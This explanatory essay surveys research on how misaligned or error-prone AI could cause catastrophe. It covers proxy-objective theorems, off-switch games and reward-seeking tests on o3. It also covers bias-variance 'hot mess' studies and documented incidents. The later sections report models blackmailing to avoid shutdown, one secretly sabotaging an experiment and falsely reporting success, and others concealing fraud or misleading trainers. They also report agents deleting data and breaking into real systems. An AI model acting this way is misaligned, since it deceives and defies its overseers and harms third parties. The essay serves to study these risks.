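Random behaviour is safe here partly by definition, since the safety threshold can't be higher than the contemporary value. But there is good reason to set the threshold this way, because in many settings it takes skill to do serious damage. The grid agent, for example, would need considerable competence just to get a code change accepted. This supports the classic argument's claim that an AI is dangerous because it is good at achieving its goals.

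The reasoning doesn't apply to a system that already has direct control of something dangerous. An agent that could operate the grid's circuit breakers might cause a blackout by switching them at random. The theorem does not cover accidents like this, which come from error and inconsistent behaviour.

### Harm without prediction

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents an earlier result that does not require the agent to predict anything. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the robot's proxy objective includes only some of them. The robot changes the world in small steps that keep increasing the proxy. Because the attributes compete for limited resources, the robot can eventually raise the ones in the proxy only by lowering the others.

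Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but puts only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. Suppose no value can fall below zero and the site starts with high diversity and well-being.

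| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the site improves by both measures. After the midpoint the proxy keeps rising, but the true value falls and ends below its starting level. A designer who judged the robot by its early results would see nothing wrong.

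Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. They also show that the result will be arbitrarily bad if, roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute can fall far enough.

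These results hold however the robot optimises, so in this model a system can do great harm without foresight. A website, for example, could follow the same path by trial and error, making small changes to its rankings and keeping those that raise revenue or engagement. It would not need a world model or an estimate of what its users were losing.

However, the harm builds up gradually, and the theorem assumes that nobody intervenes. People might stop a website long before the harm was at its worst. Like a harmful new organism, a website could cause an existential catastrophe only if people couldn't stop the damage in time.

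A proxy can also produce a terrible policy when it is only slightly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that passes through a useful intermediate state on the way to its real goal. The proxy is correct except that it gives the intermediate state a twentieth of the reward for the goal. Suppose the goal is worth 1,000 and the agent can reach it only about once every 1,000 steps, so pursuing it earns an average of about 1 per step. Staying in the intermediate state earns 50 per step under the proxy, so the agent stays there and never reaches the goal. Similarly, an AI whose training slightly rewarded it for having resources might go on gathering them for their own sake.

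### Do trained models side with their graders?

All these results assume that an AI pursues its proxy. Developers usually stop training a language model before they release it, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it. It might still behave as though it were. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes models follow the preferences of their grader, the automated process that scores their answers.

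This is hard to test because a model pursuing a high score and a model trying to help will do the same thing whenever the grader rewards help. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore gave models false beliefs about what the grader rewards. They did this by training the models further on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, that described the false claims as facts. If the claims had appeared only in the prompt, a capable model might have disbelieved them or suspected a test.

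If a model learns only that the grader likes a certain style of code, it may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. So the documents also described a second authority whose preferences were the opposite of the grader's. The researchers trained one copy of each model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed, then compared what the two copies did.

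They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by using it. According to one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse.

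| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the models faced bad consequences unless they falsified reports to a regulator.

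The researchers also used harmless preferences, such as for single or double quotation marks, to test whether the models would side with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader during training. Their preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little, so they had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

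To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models they had trained to please a particular authority. The method usually identified the right authority, though a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. On one choice of coding style, the gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

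The experiment shows that a model can know what its developers want and do something else. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leadership regards broken commitments as failures, described its plan as deception, and then carried it out. The model recognised that its developers would object, unlike an agent that has never learned what people value. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account of the work, gives a simpler example in which a user asks for a random odd number, a stray block of data indicates that the grader rewards even ones, and the model answers 4.

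This evidence is limited because breaking a promise about a file-editing tool is very different from causing a catastrophe. It also comes from a single training run, most of the tasks were short, and training on the documents may have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. Still, the evidence makes it harder to argue that the idea of trained models pursuing a proxy is just an artefact of the mathematics.

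### Weaker agents, revised objectives and rules

The theorem concerns an agent with unlimited ability to optimise, so one reply is to limit that ability. Marklund and colleagues prove that this can work, in a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". No matter how little information the designer supplies, some proxy and some degree of optimisation together do better than the contemporary value. The main condition is that some of the best uninformed policies could turn out better than others.

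In the proof, this proxy is a scaled-down copy of the true reward with random noise added. Real proxies often err in a consistent direction. For example, a count of outages understates the harm of a national blackout because it counts the blackout as one outage, the same as a local one. Developers therefore can't use the result to work out how far they can safely optimise their own proxy.

Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself or by stopping its training early. Marklund and colleagues interpret both methods as restricting what the agent learns about its environment. In their model, an agent can be safer because it foresees less. A grid agent that never discovered how to alter the simulator would only filter the sensor readings. But restricting what an agent learns also gives up much of the benefit of a more capable agent.

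Designers can also revise the objective as they see what the agent does, whereas the theorem assumes they set it once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revision can work in their model. At each stage, the person puts the attributes that currently matter most in the proxy, then changes it before the attributes left out have fallen too far. On the website, that might mean adding well-being at the midpoint. This produces steady improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources, doesn't change the world faster than people can react, and doesn't stop them from changing the proxy. A superintelligence might fail to meet the last two conditions, and according to the classic argument it would have reason to resist having its goal changed.

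The theorem also applies only to objectives that score outcomes. A designer could instead forbid certain actions whatever their results, or train an AI to imitate what people do. A rule against editing the simulator would have blocked the grid agent's plan, assuming the unaltered simulator would have detected the danger. But designers have to anticipate which actions to forbid. Imitation avoids that problem but gives up much of what people hope to gain from superintelligence. Marklund and colleagues point out that rewarding outcomes lets a designer ask for a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

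### Machines that are unsure what people want

Stuart Russell and his colleagues propose a different kind of agent, which tries to give people what they want but is uncertain what that is. Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to resist being turned off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues ask when a robot would instead leave its off switch working.

In their game, the robot has three options when considering an action. It can act at once, bypassing human oversight. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of zero. Or it can propose the action and wait, giving a person the chance to switch it off.

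Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the person knows the action's value and chooses rationally, they will allow it if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot waits because a decision to switch it off would be evidence that the action was a mistake.

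The robot will behave this way as long as it thinks the person might object and treats an objection as information, even if it doesn't foresee a disaster. If it were certain that the action was worth 10, it would gain nothing by waiting, and any chance that the person would press the switch by mistake would give it a reason to disable the switch.

Human error also matters when the robot is uncertain. If the person makes the wrong choice 30% of the time, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 20 = 4.4, which is slightly better than acting at once. At 40%, waiting is worth only 3.2, so the robot acts without waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't let the toddler it is taking to preschool turn it off. A superintelligence might similarly regard adults as too error-prone to be allowed to turn it off.

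Later work relaxes some of the original assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the person is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty isn't enough, as the example with 40% error shows. The robot may also become less uncertain as it learns, which would give it less reason to wait.

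All this assumes the robot's goal is to serve the person. As with Bensinger's seed, someone still has to build a system with that goal. The experiment with o3 suggests that ordinary training can push a model towards serving its grader.

Another proposal, *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, addresses hazards that designers forget. In its example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with only dirt, grass and targets. The robot then encounters lava, which she never considered. If it takes her objective literally, it may drive straight into it.

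Their robot instead treats the objective as evidence of what Alice wants. An objective with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on her test maps, so the robot can't tell whether she would mind. It considers a range of objectives that fit the evidence and chooses a route that does well even under the worst of them. In simulations, this robot entered lava much less often than one that took the objective literally, even when no part of its program identified lava as a type of terrain.

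The robot avoids the lava without foreseeing harm, because it recognises that the lava lies outside the situations Alice had in mind. A grid agent built this way might leave the safety thresholds alone for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The method can also fail if none of the objectives the robot considers is close to what Alice wants. The researchers suggest that the robot should ask her about unfamiliar situations, which would help only if she could understand what it was proposing.

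## Catastrophe through error and inconsistent behaviour

The grid agent causes a blackout because it pursues its proxy objective so well. A capable AI might instead cause a disaster without pursuing any wrong goal. It might run a power grid properly for years, then make a senseless change to the software that it would not repeat if given the same job again. If errors like this can do enough damage, an AI can be dangerous without a consistent goal or any foresight of the harm.

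### The hot mess theory

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that the paperclip story relies on the rarely stated assumption that the AI is "supercoherent" as well as superintelligent. A supercoherent AI's behaviour would fit the pursuit of a fixed goal much better than any person's or institution's does. People are apparently the most intelligent creatures on Earth, he observed, yet they change their goals and sabotage their own plans. He proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory.

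To test the idea, he recruited 14 acquaintances who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both, and did not tell them his hypothesis. Some of them listed well-known people, other organisms, institutions and machine learning models, 60 in all. Five ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. Among living creatures, institutions and machine learning models alike, the entities that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be those the other ranked as less coherent.

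Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have interpreted the question differently. They may also have mistaken complicated plans for incoherent ones. For example, a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone, but people understand fewer of the crow's actions. A participant in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, an online discussion of the survey, suggested another problem. An institution can become well known by being intelligent or by being coherent, so the two qualities could seem opposed among famous institutions even if they are unrelated in general.

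Even if the theory is right, a less coherent AI could be more dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. Suppose one AI has 10 units of capability and applies 80% of them coherently, while its successor has 100 units and applies 30%. The successor is less coherent but almost four times as effective. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* similarly argues that how much influence a system has on its environment is what matters.

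### Splitting error into bias and variance

Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein helped to test the theory on AI models directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and split their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

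The researchers calculated this in several ways, with similar results. The simplest uses the Brier score, a standard measure of error in forecasts. Suppose a question has four options, A is correct, and the model picks one option on each attempt. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the shares of attempts on which it picks each option, then

bias² = (1 − *a*)² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*²

variance = 1 − *a*² − *b*² − *c*² − *d*².

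Here are the results for four imaginary models that each answer the question 30 times.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B 30 times | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| A 12 times, B 18 times | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.2 | 40% |
| A 12 times, B, C and D 6 times each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 60% |
| A 27 times, B 3 times | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 90% |

Two of these models are right 12 times and have the same total error, but one keeps giving the same wrong answer while the other spreads its mistakes evenly. The model that is right 27 times has the highest error-incoherence, even though it gives the same wrong answer whenever it errs, because variance depends on how far each answer is from the model's average answer. An occasional mistake is far from that average even if it is always the same mistake. A model that did the same harmful thing on one attempt in ten would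 have the same error-incoherence.

### What the experiments found

In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They used GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. They also used SWE-bench, where models fix real software faults and automated tests check the code, and a set of questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals. The models made at least 30 attempts at each question or task. In a check with 100 attempts per question, the overall estimates of bias and variance stabilised after about 30.

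Their most robust finding is that error-incoherence rises as models reason for longer or take more actions. Difficulty alone can't explain this, though harder questions do take longer and might lead to more scattered mistakes. When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, those longer than the median had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, although their accuracy was similar.

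The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, were more accurate at every level of difficulty. On easy MMLU questions, their remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not become more incoherent on the hardest questions. Where error-incoherence rose, larger models still made fewer errors, and the rise occurred because their bias fell faster than their variance.

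The same thing happened in an artificial task. The researchers trained small models, ranging from 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. They let each model take 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

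One way to reduce variance is ensembling, or averaging several attempts. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. In the table above, averaging eight attempts by the model that spreads its mistakes evenly would cut its variance from 0.72 to 0.09 and its error-incoherence from 60% to about 16%. Ensembling is harder with actions, because an AI can't open a dam's gates eight times and average the results, though it could compare eight plans before opening them.

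Larger reasoning budgets, which let a model reason for longer before answering, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. This is compatible with the main finding, which concerns attempts that run unusually long within a given budget. A larger budget may help a model correct its mistakes, whereas an attempt may run unusually long because the model is confused. Error-incoherence rose much more on those long attempts than it fell with a larger budget.

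### Would future failures look like industrial accidents?

Hägele and colleagues see their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained the AI to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

They make an exception for goals that developers train for by mistake. Bias can arise because a model departs from its training objective, or because the objective departs from what its designers want. The researchers think their tasks involved little of the second kind, since multiple-choice questions have correct answers. They worry that when designers specify an objective badly, this second kind will account for most of the remaining error as models improve. The grid agent's objective is badly specified in this way, so their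 results are no reason to worry less about proxy objectives.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence doesn't measure how well an AI pursues its goals. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have extremely high error-incoherence, yet it would hardly ever fail. The essay also argues that the small models in the artificial task had high bias because they lacked ability, not because they had different goals. If so, we can't learn much from the experiment about a superintelligence with the wrong goal.

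In replies to the essay, the researchers accepted that they had overstated some of the implications, especially in their blog post. They revised the post, and the current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" where the conference abstract used "incoherence". One of them still defended extrapolating from small models, because measured trends in AI have often continued in much larger systems. He expected such trends to predict a superintelligence's errors better than thought experiments would.

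The two sides also disagreed about an AI that hides its goal. The researcher argued that such an AI would count as biased because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers did not want. The critic, replying to a commenter who had defended the paper, wrote that such an AI could look friendly and inconsistent while people were measuring it. The critic is right on this point, because an AI waiting for a chance to take over would show no bias towards a takeover in tests that gave it no such chance.

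Still, the experiments provide some evidence about the errors of the models tested. As the commenter who defended the paper pointed out, a capable AI with the wrong goal should usually do whatever best serves that goal, so its failures should be consistent. Scattered failures are therefore at least weak evidence that an AI is confused rather than pursuing a different goal. There are exceptions, such as games in which the best strategy is to choose moves at random.

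The researchers also acknowledged that they had not studied whether the errors within one attempt are consistent with each other. An AI might adopt a different goal in each run and pursue it steadily throughout. Its error-incoherence would be high, but one long run might be enough to cause a disaster. The same commenter considered such an AI unlikely, because an AI that could lose track of its goal between runs would probably lose track of it during a long run too.

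*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that consistency remained low and had improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Each model attempted every task five times. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, the task's consistency score is (2*p* − 1)², so an agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. This score measures how much an agent's results vary, not what share of its error comes from variance, so it doesn't show whether the trend in error-incoherence holds for these models.

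Longer tasks do not always make results more variable. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports that in one group of tasks, the success rate of GPT-5 models fell from 93% to 7% as the tasks got longer. Results varied most between runs at intermediate lengths, and varied little at the longest lengths because the agents failed nearly every time.

### An inconsistent AI can still foresee harm

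Suppose the dam AI faces the same snowmelt 30 times and releases the water three times. It may have predicted the flood every time but cared less about the town those three times. In the earlier calculation, its harm estimate would stay at 0.9 while its harm weight fell to zero. An AI can also make the same mistake every time without foreseeing the flood, if it always relies on the map with the missing flood wall.

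| | Predicts the flood | Does not predict the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Always puts electricity first | Always trusts the old map |
| Inconsistent | Gives the town a different weight on each attempt | Misreads the river gauge on some attempts |

Error-incoherence can't distinguish between the two columns, because it depends on what a model does and not on what it expects. For example, when researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it switched between two answers on almost every attempt. They chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set. The switching doesn't show whether the model's predictions changed or only its preferences.

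An AI might also foresee that it will sometimes fail without knowing when. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents how confident they were after each task. Recent models' stated confidence matched their actual success rate more closely than older models' did. On one of the two benchmarks, however, recent models were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures. Similarly, an AI controlling a dam might know that it misreads the gauge one time in ten, but not that it is misreading it now. If it then opened the gates and caused a flood, it would have foreseen a 10% risk of flooding but would not have expected the flood to happen.

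### How ordinary errors grow

An AI's individual errors can be hard to see. Sohl-Dickstein thought incoherence, unlike a hidden goal, would be obvious at every stage of development, which is true of an AI that fails all the time but not always of one that fails occasionally. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in which AI agents wrote software, operated computers or analysed scientific data. After its first mistake, an agent completed the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake.

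One of the agents ran out of disk space while building a project, so it cleared the largest directory it could find. This deleted the only copy of an experiment and destroyed weeks of computation. The agent finished the project, and the benchmark scored the run as a success. To cause this loss, the agent needed to predict only that deleting files would free up space.

Errors also led to more errors. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. For example, suppose an agent gets 5% of steps wrong after a correct step and 60% wrong after a mistake. In a long run, about 11% of its steps will be wrong, and its mistakes will come in clusters. An agent that has misunderstood its situation can therefore keep making things worse for some time, even if it wouldn't have misunderstood on another attempt. Feedback helped software agents, which often missed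 their own mistakes but recovered because the environment exposed them. Agents operating computers noticed more of their mistakes but got stuck.

Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents explains how small failures can become catastrophes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* summarises the theory as holding that highly complex, tightly coupled systems are inherently prone to accidents in which minor failures interact in ways nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects others, so people have little time to intervene.

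Suppose the dam AI misreads a gauge and opens a gate slightly too far. The extra water floods a substation, cutting the power to the motor that closes the gate. The substation also supplies the phone network, so the engineers can't warn the town. Each failure alone would be a nuisance, but together they could drown people. If the gate had a hand crank, or the phones had a separate power supply, the misreading might do no harm.

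An accident may not even require a part to fail. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies this tradition to AI, cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson on this point. The dam AI might lower the reservoir before a storm, as its designers intended, on the day the town removes its flood barrier for scheduled maintenance, and the released water would flood the town. Perrow calls such accidents normal because they are among the things the system can do. The designers would probably have changed the design if they had foreseen them.

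An AI that understands the whole system might foresee an accident its designers missed, but one that knows only its own part of the system has little chance of doing so. Normal accidents are therefore most relevant to capable systems with gaps in their knowledge, and less so to a superintelligence.

Inconsistent errors are less likely than consistent ones to happen everywhere at once. Suppose copies of an AI run 1,000 dams, and each copy has a 1% chance per year of causing a flood through a random error. About ten dams will flood each year, and the chance of all 1,000 flooding in the same year is practically zero. Now suppose all the copies make the same mistake in a type of weather that hits all the dams together once a century. The average is still ten floods a year, but all 1,000 happen together. If the dams are tightly coupled, random errors can also lead to many floods together, because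 one flood might set off the others.

### Could errors alone cause extinction?

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, writes that none of his team's extinction scenarios "could happen by accident". The team examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They concluded that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but that disease or extremely powerful greenhouse gases might kill everyone.

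His main reason is that people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. A disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. To kill everyone, an AI would need to have extinction as its goal and to control the relevant physical systems. It would also have to persuade people to help it, hide its actions, and keep operating after society collapsed.

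The last of these matters so much because a second disaster is far more likely than the first to leave no survivors. Suppose humanity consists of 1,000 isolated communities, each with an independent 1% chance of surviving a disaster. On average ten will survive, and the chance that none will is about 1 in 23,000. If a second disaster is just as deadly to the survivors, the chance that nobody is left rises to about 90%. An AI that keeps trying can cause that second disaster, whereas one that made a terrible mistake has no particular reason to make another and may have destroyed the power stations and factories it depends on.

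However, an AI could keep causing harm without wanting anyone to die. In MIRI's scenario, the factories produce waste heat that kills people for as long as the AI wants more factories. Vermeer's team asked whether an AI that tried to cause extinction could succeed, so their list of requirements doesn't rule out unintended extinction. The list does suggest that something has to sustain the damage, which a passing error would not normally do.

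The opposite answer rests on how much more powerful than people a superintelligence would be. One participant in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* compares people with amoebas. People may be much less coherent than amoebas, but they constantly kill amoebas by cleaning their homes or spilling chemicals, often without noticing. A superintelligence could be equally careless with us, and if it were powerful enough, we might not survive its mistakes.

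The comparison shows that a powerful, incoherent agent can kill weaker creatures by accident, but not that it would kill all of them, since amoebas still exist. People have driven other species to extinction without meaning to, typically by hunting them or clearing their habitats for years. These extinctions were side effects of steadily pursuing food or land, so they resemble MIRI's factories more than a spilled bottle of bleach.

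An error could still cause extinction if it released something that kept spreading without help. A harmful organism could reproduce long after the AI that designed it had stopped working. Isolated communities might escape a disease, as Vermeer expects, but his calculation would be less reassuring if the organism destroyed something they all needed, because the chances of survival in the example above would no longer be independent. A single disaster could then be enough to cause extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that anyone who makes a case for extinction must explain why intervention, adaptation and attempts to preserve some people would all fail. Nobody has explained this for an ordinary software error, and it is easier to imagine an explanation for a self-spreading hazard.

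Errors could more easily cause an existential catastrophe in which some people survive. The survivors of an accidental nuclear war might never rebuild anything like civilisation, though Vermeer thinks they could rebuild the human population. An error might also create an agent that consistently steers towards catastrophe. For example, an AI with no wrong goal of its own might make a mistake while training its successor and produce a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips. The first AI need not have foreseen the catastrophe, even if its successor did.

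## What AI systems anticipated in recorded cases of harm

When an AI system does something harmful, researchers have three main ways to find out what it expected. They can read its chain of thought, the text that many language models write while working on a task. They can interrupt it and ask. Or they can change the evidence it sees, rerun it from the same point and check whether it acts differently. By late 2026 they had used all three on models that misbehaved in experiments, and on a few that broke into real organisations' computers. In some cases the model had recognised that its action was wrong, while in others it had stated, incorrectly, that there was nobody to harm.

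### Stating the harm and going ahead

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tested language models in a simulated company. In one test, according to The Jerusalem Post, Claude Opus 4 read emails suggesting that the company would shut it down, and threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. The newspaper reports blackmail and similar misconduct at rates of up to 96%. Models from every major provider in the study showed at least some willingness to engage in such misconduct, which included corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to someone's death.

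Blackmail works only if the victim would rather give in than face exposure, so a model that plans it has to predict how the victim will feel. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints a passage in which Anthropic attributed models' blackmail to "deliberate strategic reasoning" and not to confusion or error. If that is right, the models foresaw the harm and intended it as a means.

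One objection is that the set-up was contrived. An office assistant seldom learns both that it will be shut down and that an executive has a secret, and a model might treat the combination as a story that leads to blackmail. Anthropic's later explanation gives this some support. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company traced the behaviour to internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and said that newer models no longer show it. If a model was playing a part, what it wrote about the victim might reflect how such stories usually go rather than a forecast about anyone.

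In 2025 Anthropic knew of no such case outside experiments. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe a later case in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. A volunteer who maintained a software library rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

Their own experiments are also simulations, and they looked for scenarios that would make models misbehave, so the rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. But for each harmful request, they examined whether the model missed the harm or recognised it and went ahead. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked for a research team that was about to remove part of another model's capacity for introspection. Gemini objected that the model would no longer be able to withdraw its consent, but the team overruled it. Gemini reasoned that if it cancelled the experiment,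 the team would notice and restart it, and wrote, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly." It secretly made the procedure ineffective, reported a successful run, and confessed only when the project leader asked pointed questions.

Gemini intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and hid what it had done in 11 of them. It considered the experiment itself harmful. Like the city-planning AI that Shah et al. imagined, it foresaw that its colleagues would object but did not regard its own plan as harmful.

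A second scenario is harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 was working on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company. It saw a record of $35,000 paid to him personally, drafted a reply to an investor that left out the payment, and then removed the record when he called it outdated. It never wrote that it was helping to conceal a fraud. In another run it spotted the problem and refused to send the investors a misleading figure, and in a third it warned them without telling the founder. In the runs where it helped, it may not have inferred the fraud from the evidence, or it may have done so and given little weight to the investors' interests. GPT-4's answers about C-4 are open to the same doubt. GPT-5.5 tampered with the company's records in 13 of 20 runs, while DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

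Lynch and colleagues have better evidence that a prediction changed what a model did. They gave models 18 transcripts in which another AI refuses an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether that AI had complied. The correct answer was always no. In one version of the prompt, answering "no" would help train future models not to refuse. In another, a false "yes" would do this instead.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 85.6% of the time in the first version and 16.7% in the second. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 74.4% and 3.3% of the time. Both versions used the same transcripts and had the same correct answer, so the difference must come from what the models read about the consequences. Some models wrote that the truthful answer was "non-compliant", explained what it would be used for, and then gave the wrong one. Even with an explicit option to decline, several Claude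 models gave the wrong answer in up to 26.7% of cases.

The researchers had chosen transcripts about surveillance and the mistreatment of AI systems, which Claude models often treat as moral issues. Models from other companies were wrong in about 1% to 14% of cases in the first version, and might do worse on a subject chosen for them in the same way. Still, the result counts against the expectation that an AI will stop when it foresees harm, because these models foresaw something they counted as harm and it led them to mislead the people they were working for.

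### Four break-ins during security tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models entered real organisations' systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which required them to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of data. They were told that they had no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and gave them access.

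| Model | What it did | What it stated about its target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | It was simulated |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name | It was part of a replica of the internet, until near the end |
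| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user records from a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, and deleted an account | It was real, but part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system and read someone's personal information | It was part of the exercise |

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covered the first three. Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, and that this made the incidents closer to operational failures. It withdrew that explanation in September, writing in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It now found two kinds of misalignment: biased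 reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and recklessness, in which they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the exercise.

The company is most worried about Mythos 5. The Decoder reports that early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and explained away almost all evidence to the contrary. When security companies' scanners installed its software, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

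Mythos 5 was able to recognise the evidence that the system was real. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model each result from the run separately, they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only 1% that way. Anthropic also paused a replay of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It said yes in almost nine out of ten answers shortly after it committed to its plan, but almost never by the time it published the software.

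When the researchers edited the record to make the internet look more real, the model wrote more often that the target might be real but did not change its behaviour. At one point the share of replays in which it wrote this rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it still went ahead in about 45% of them. It abandoned the original route only when a line of text stated outright that the target was a live computer on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the software in 22% of replays.

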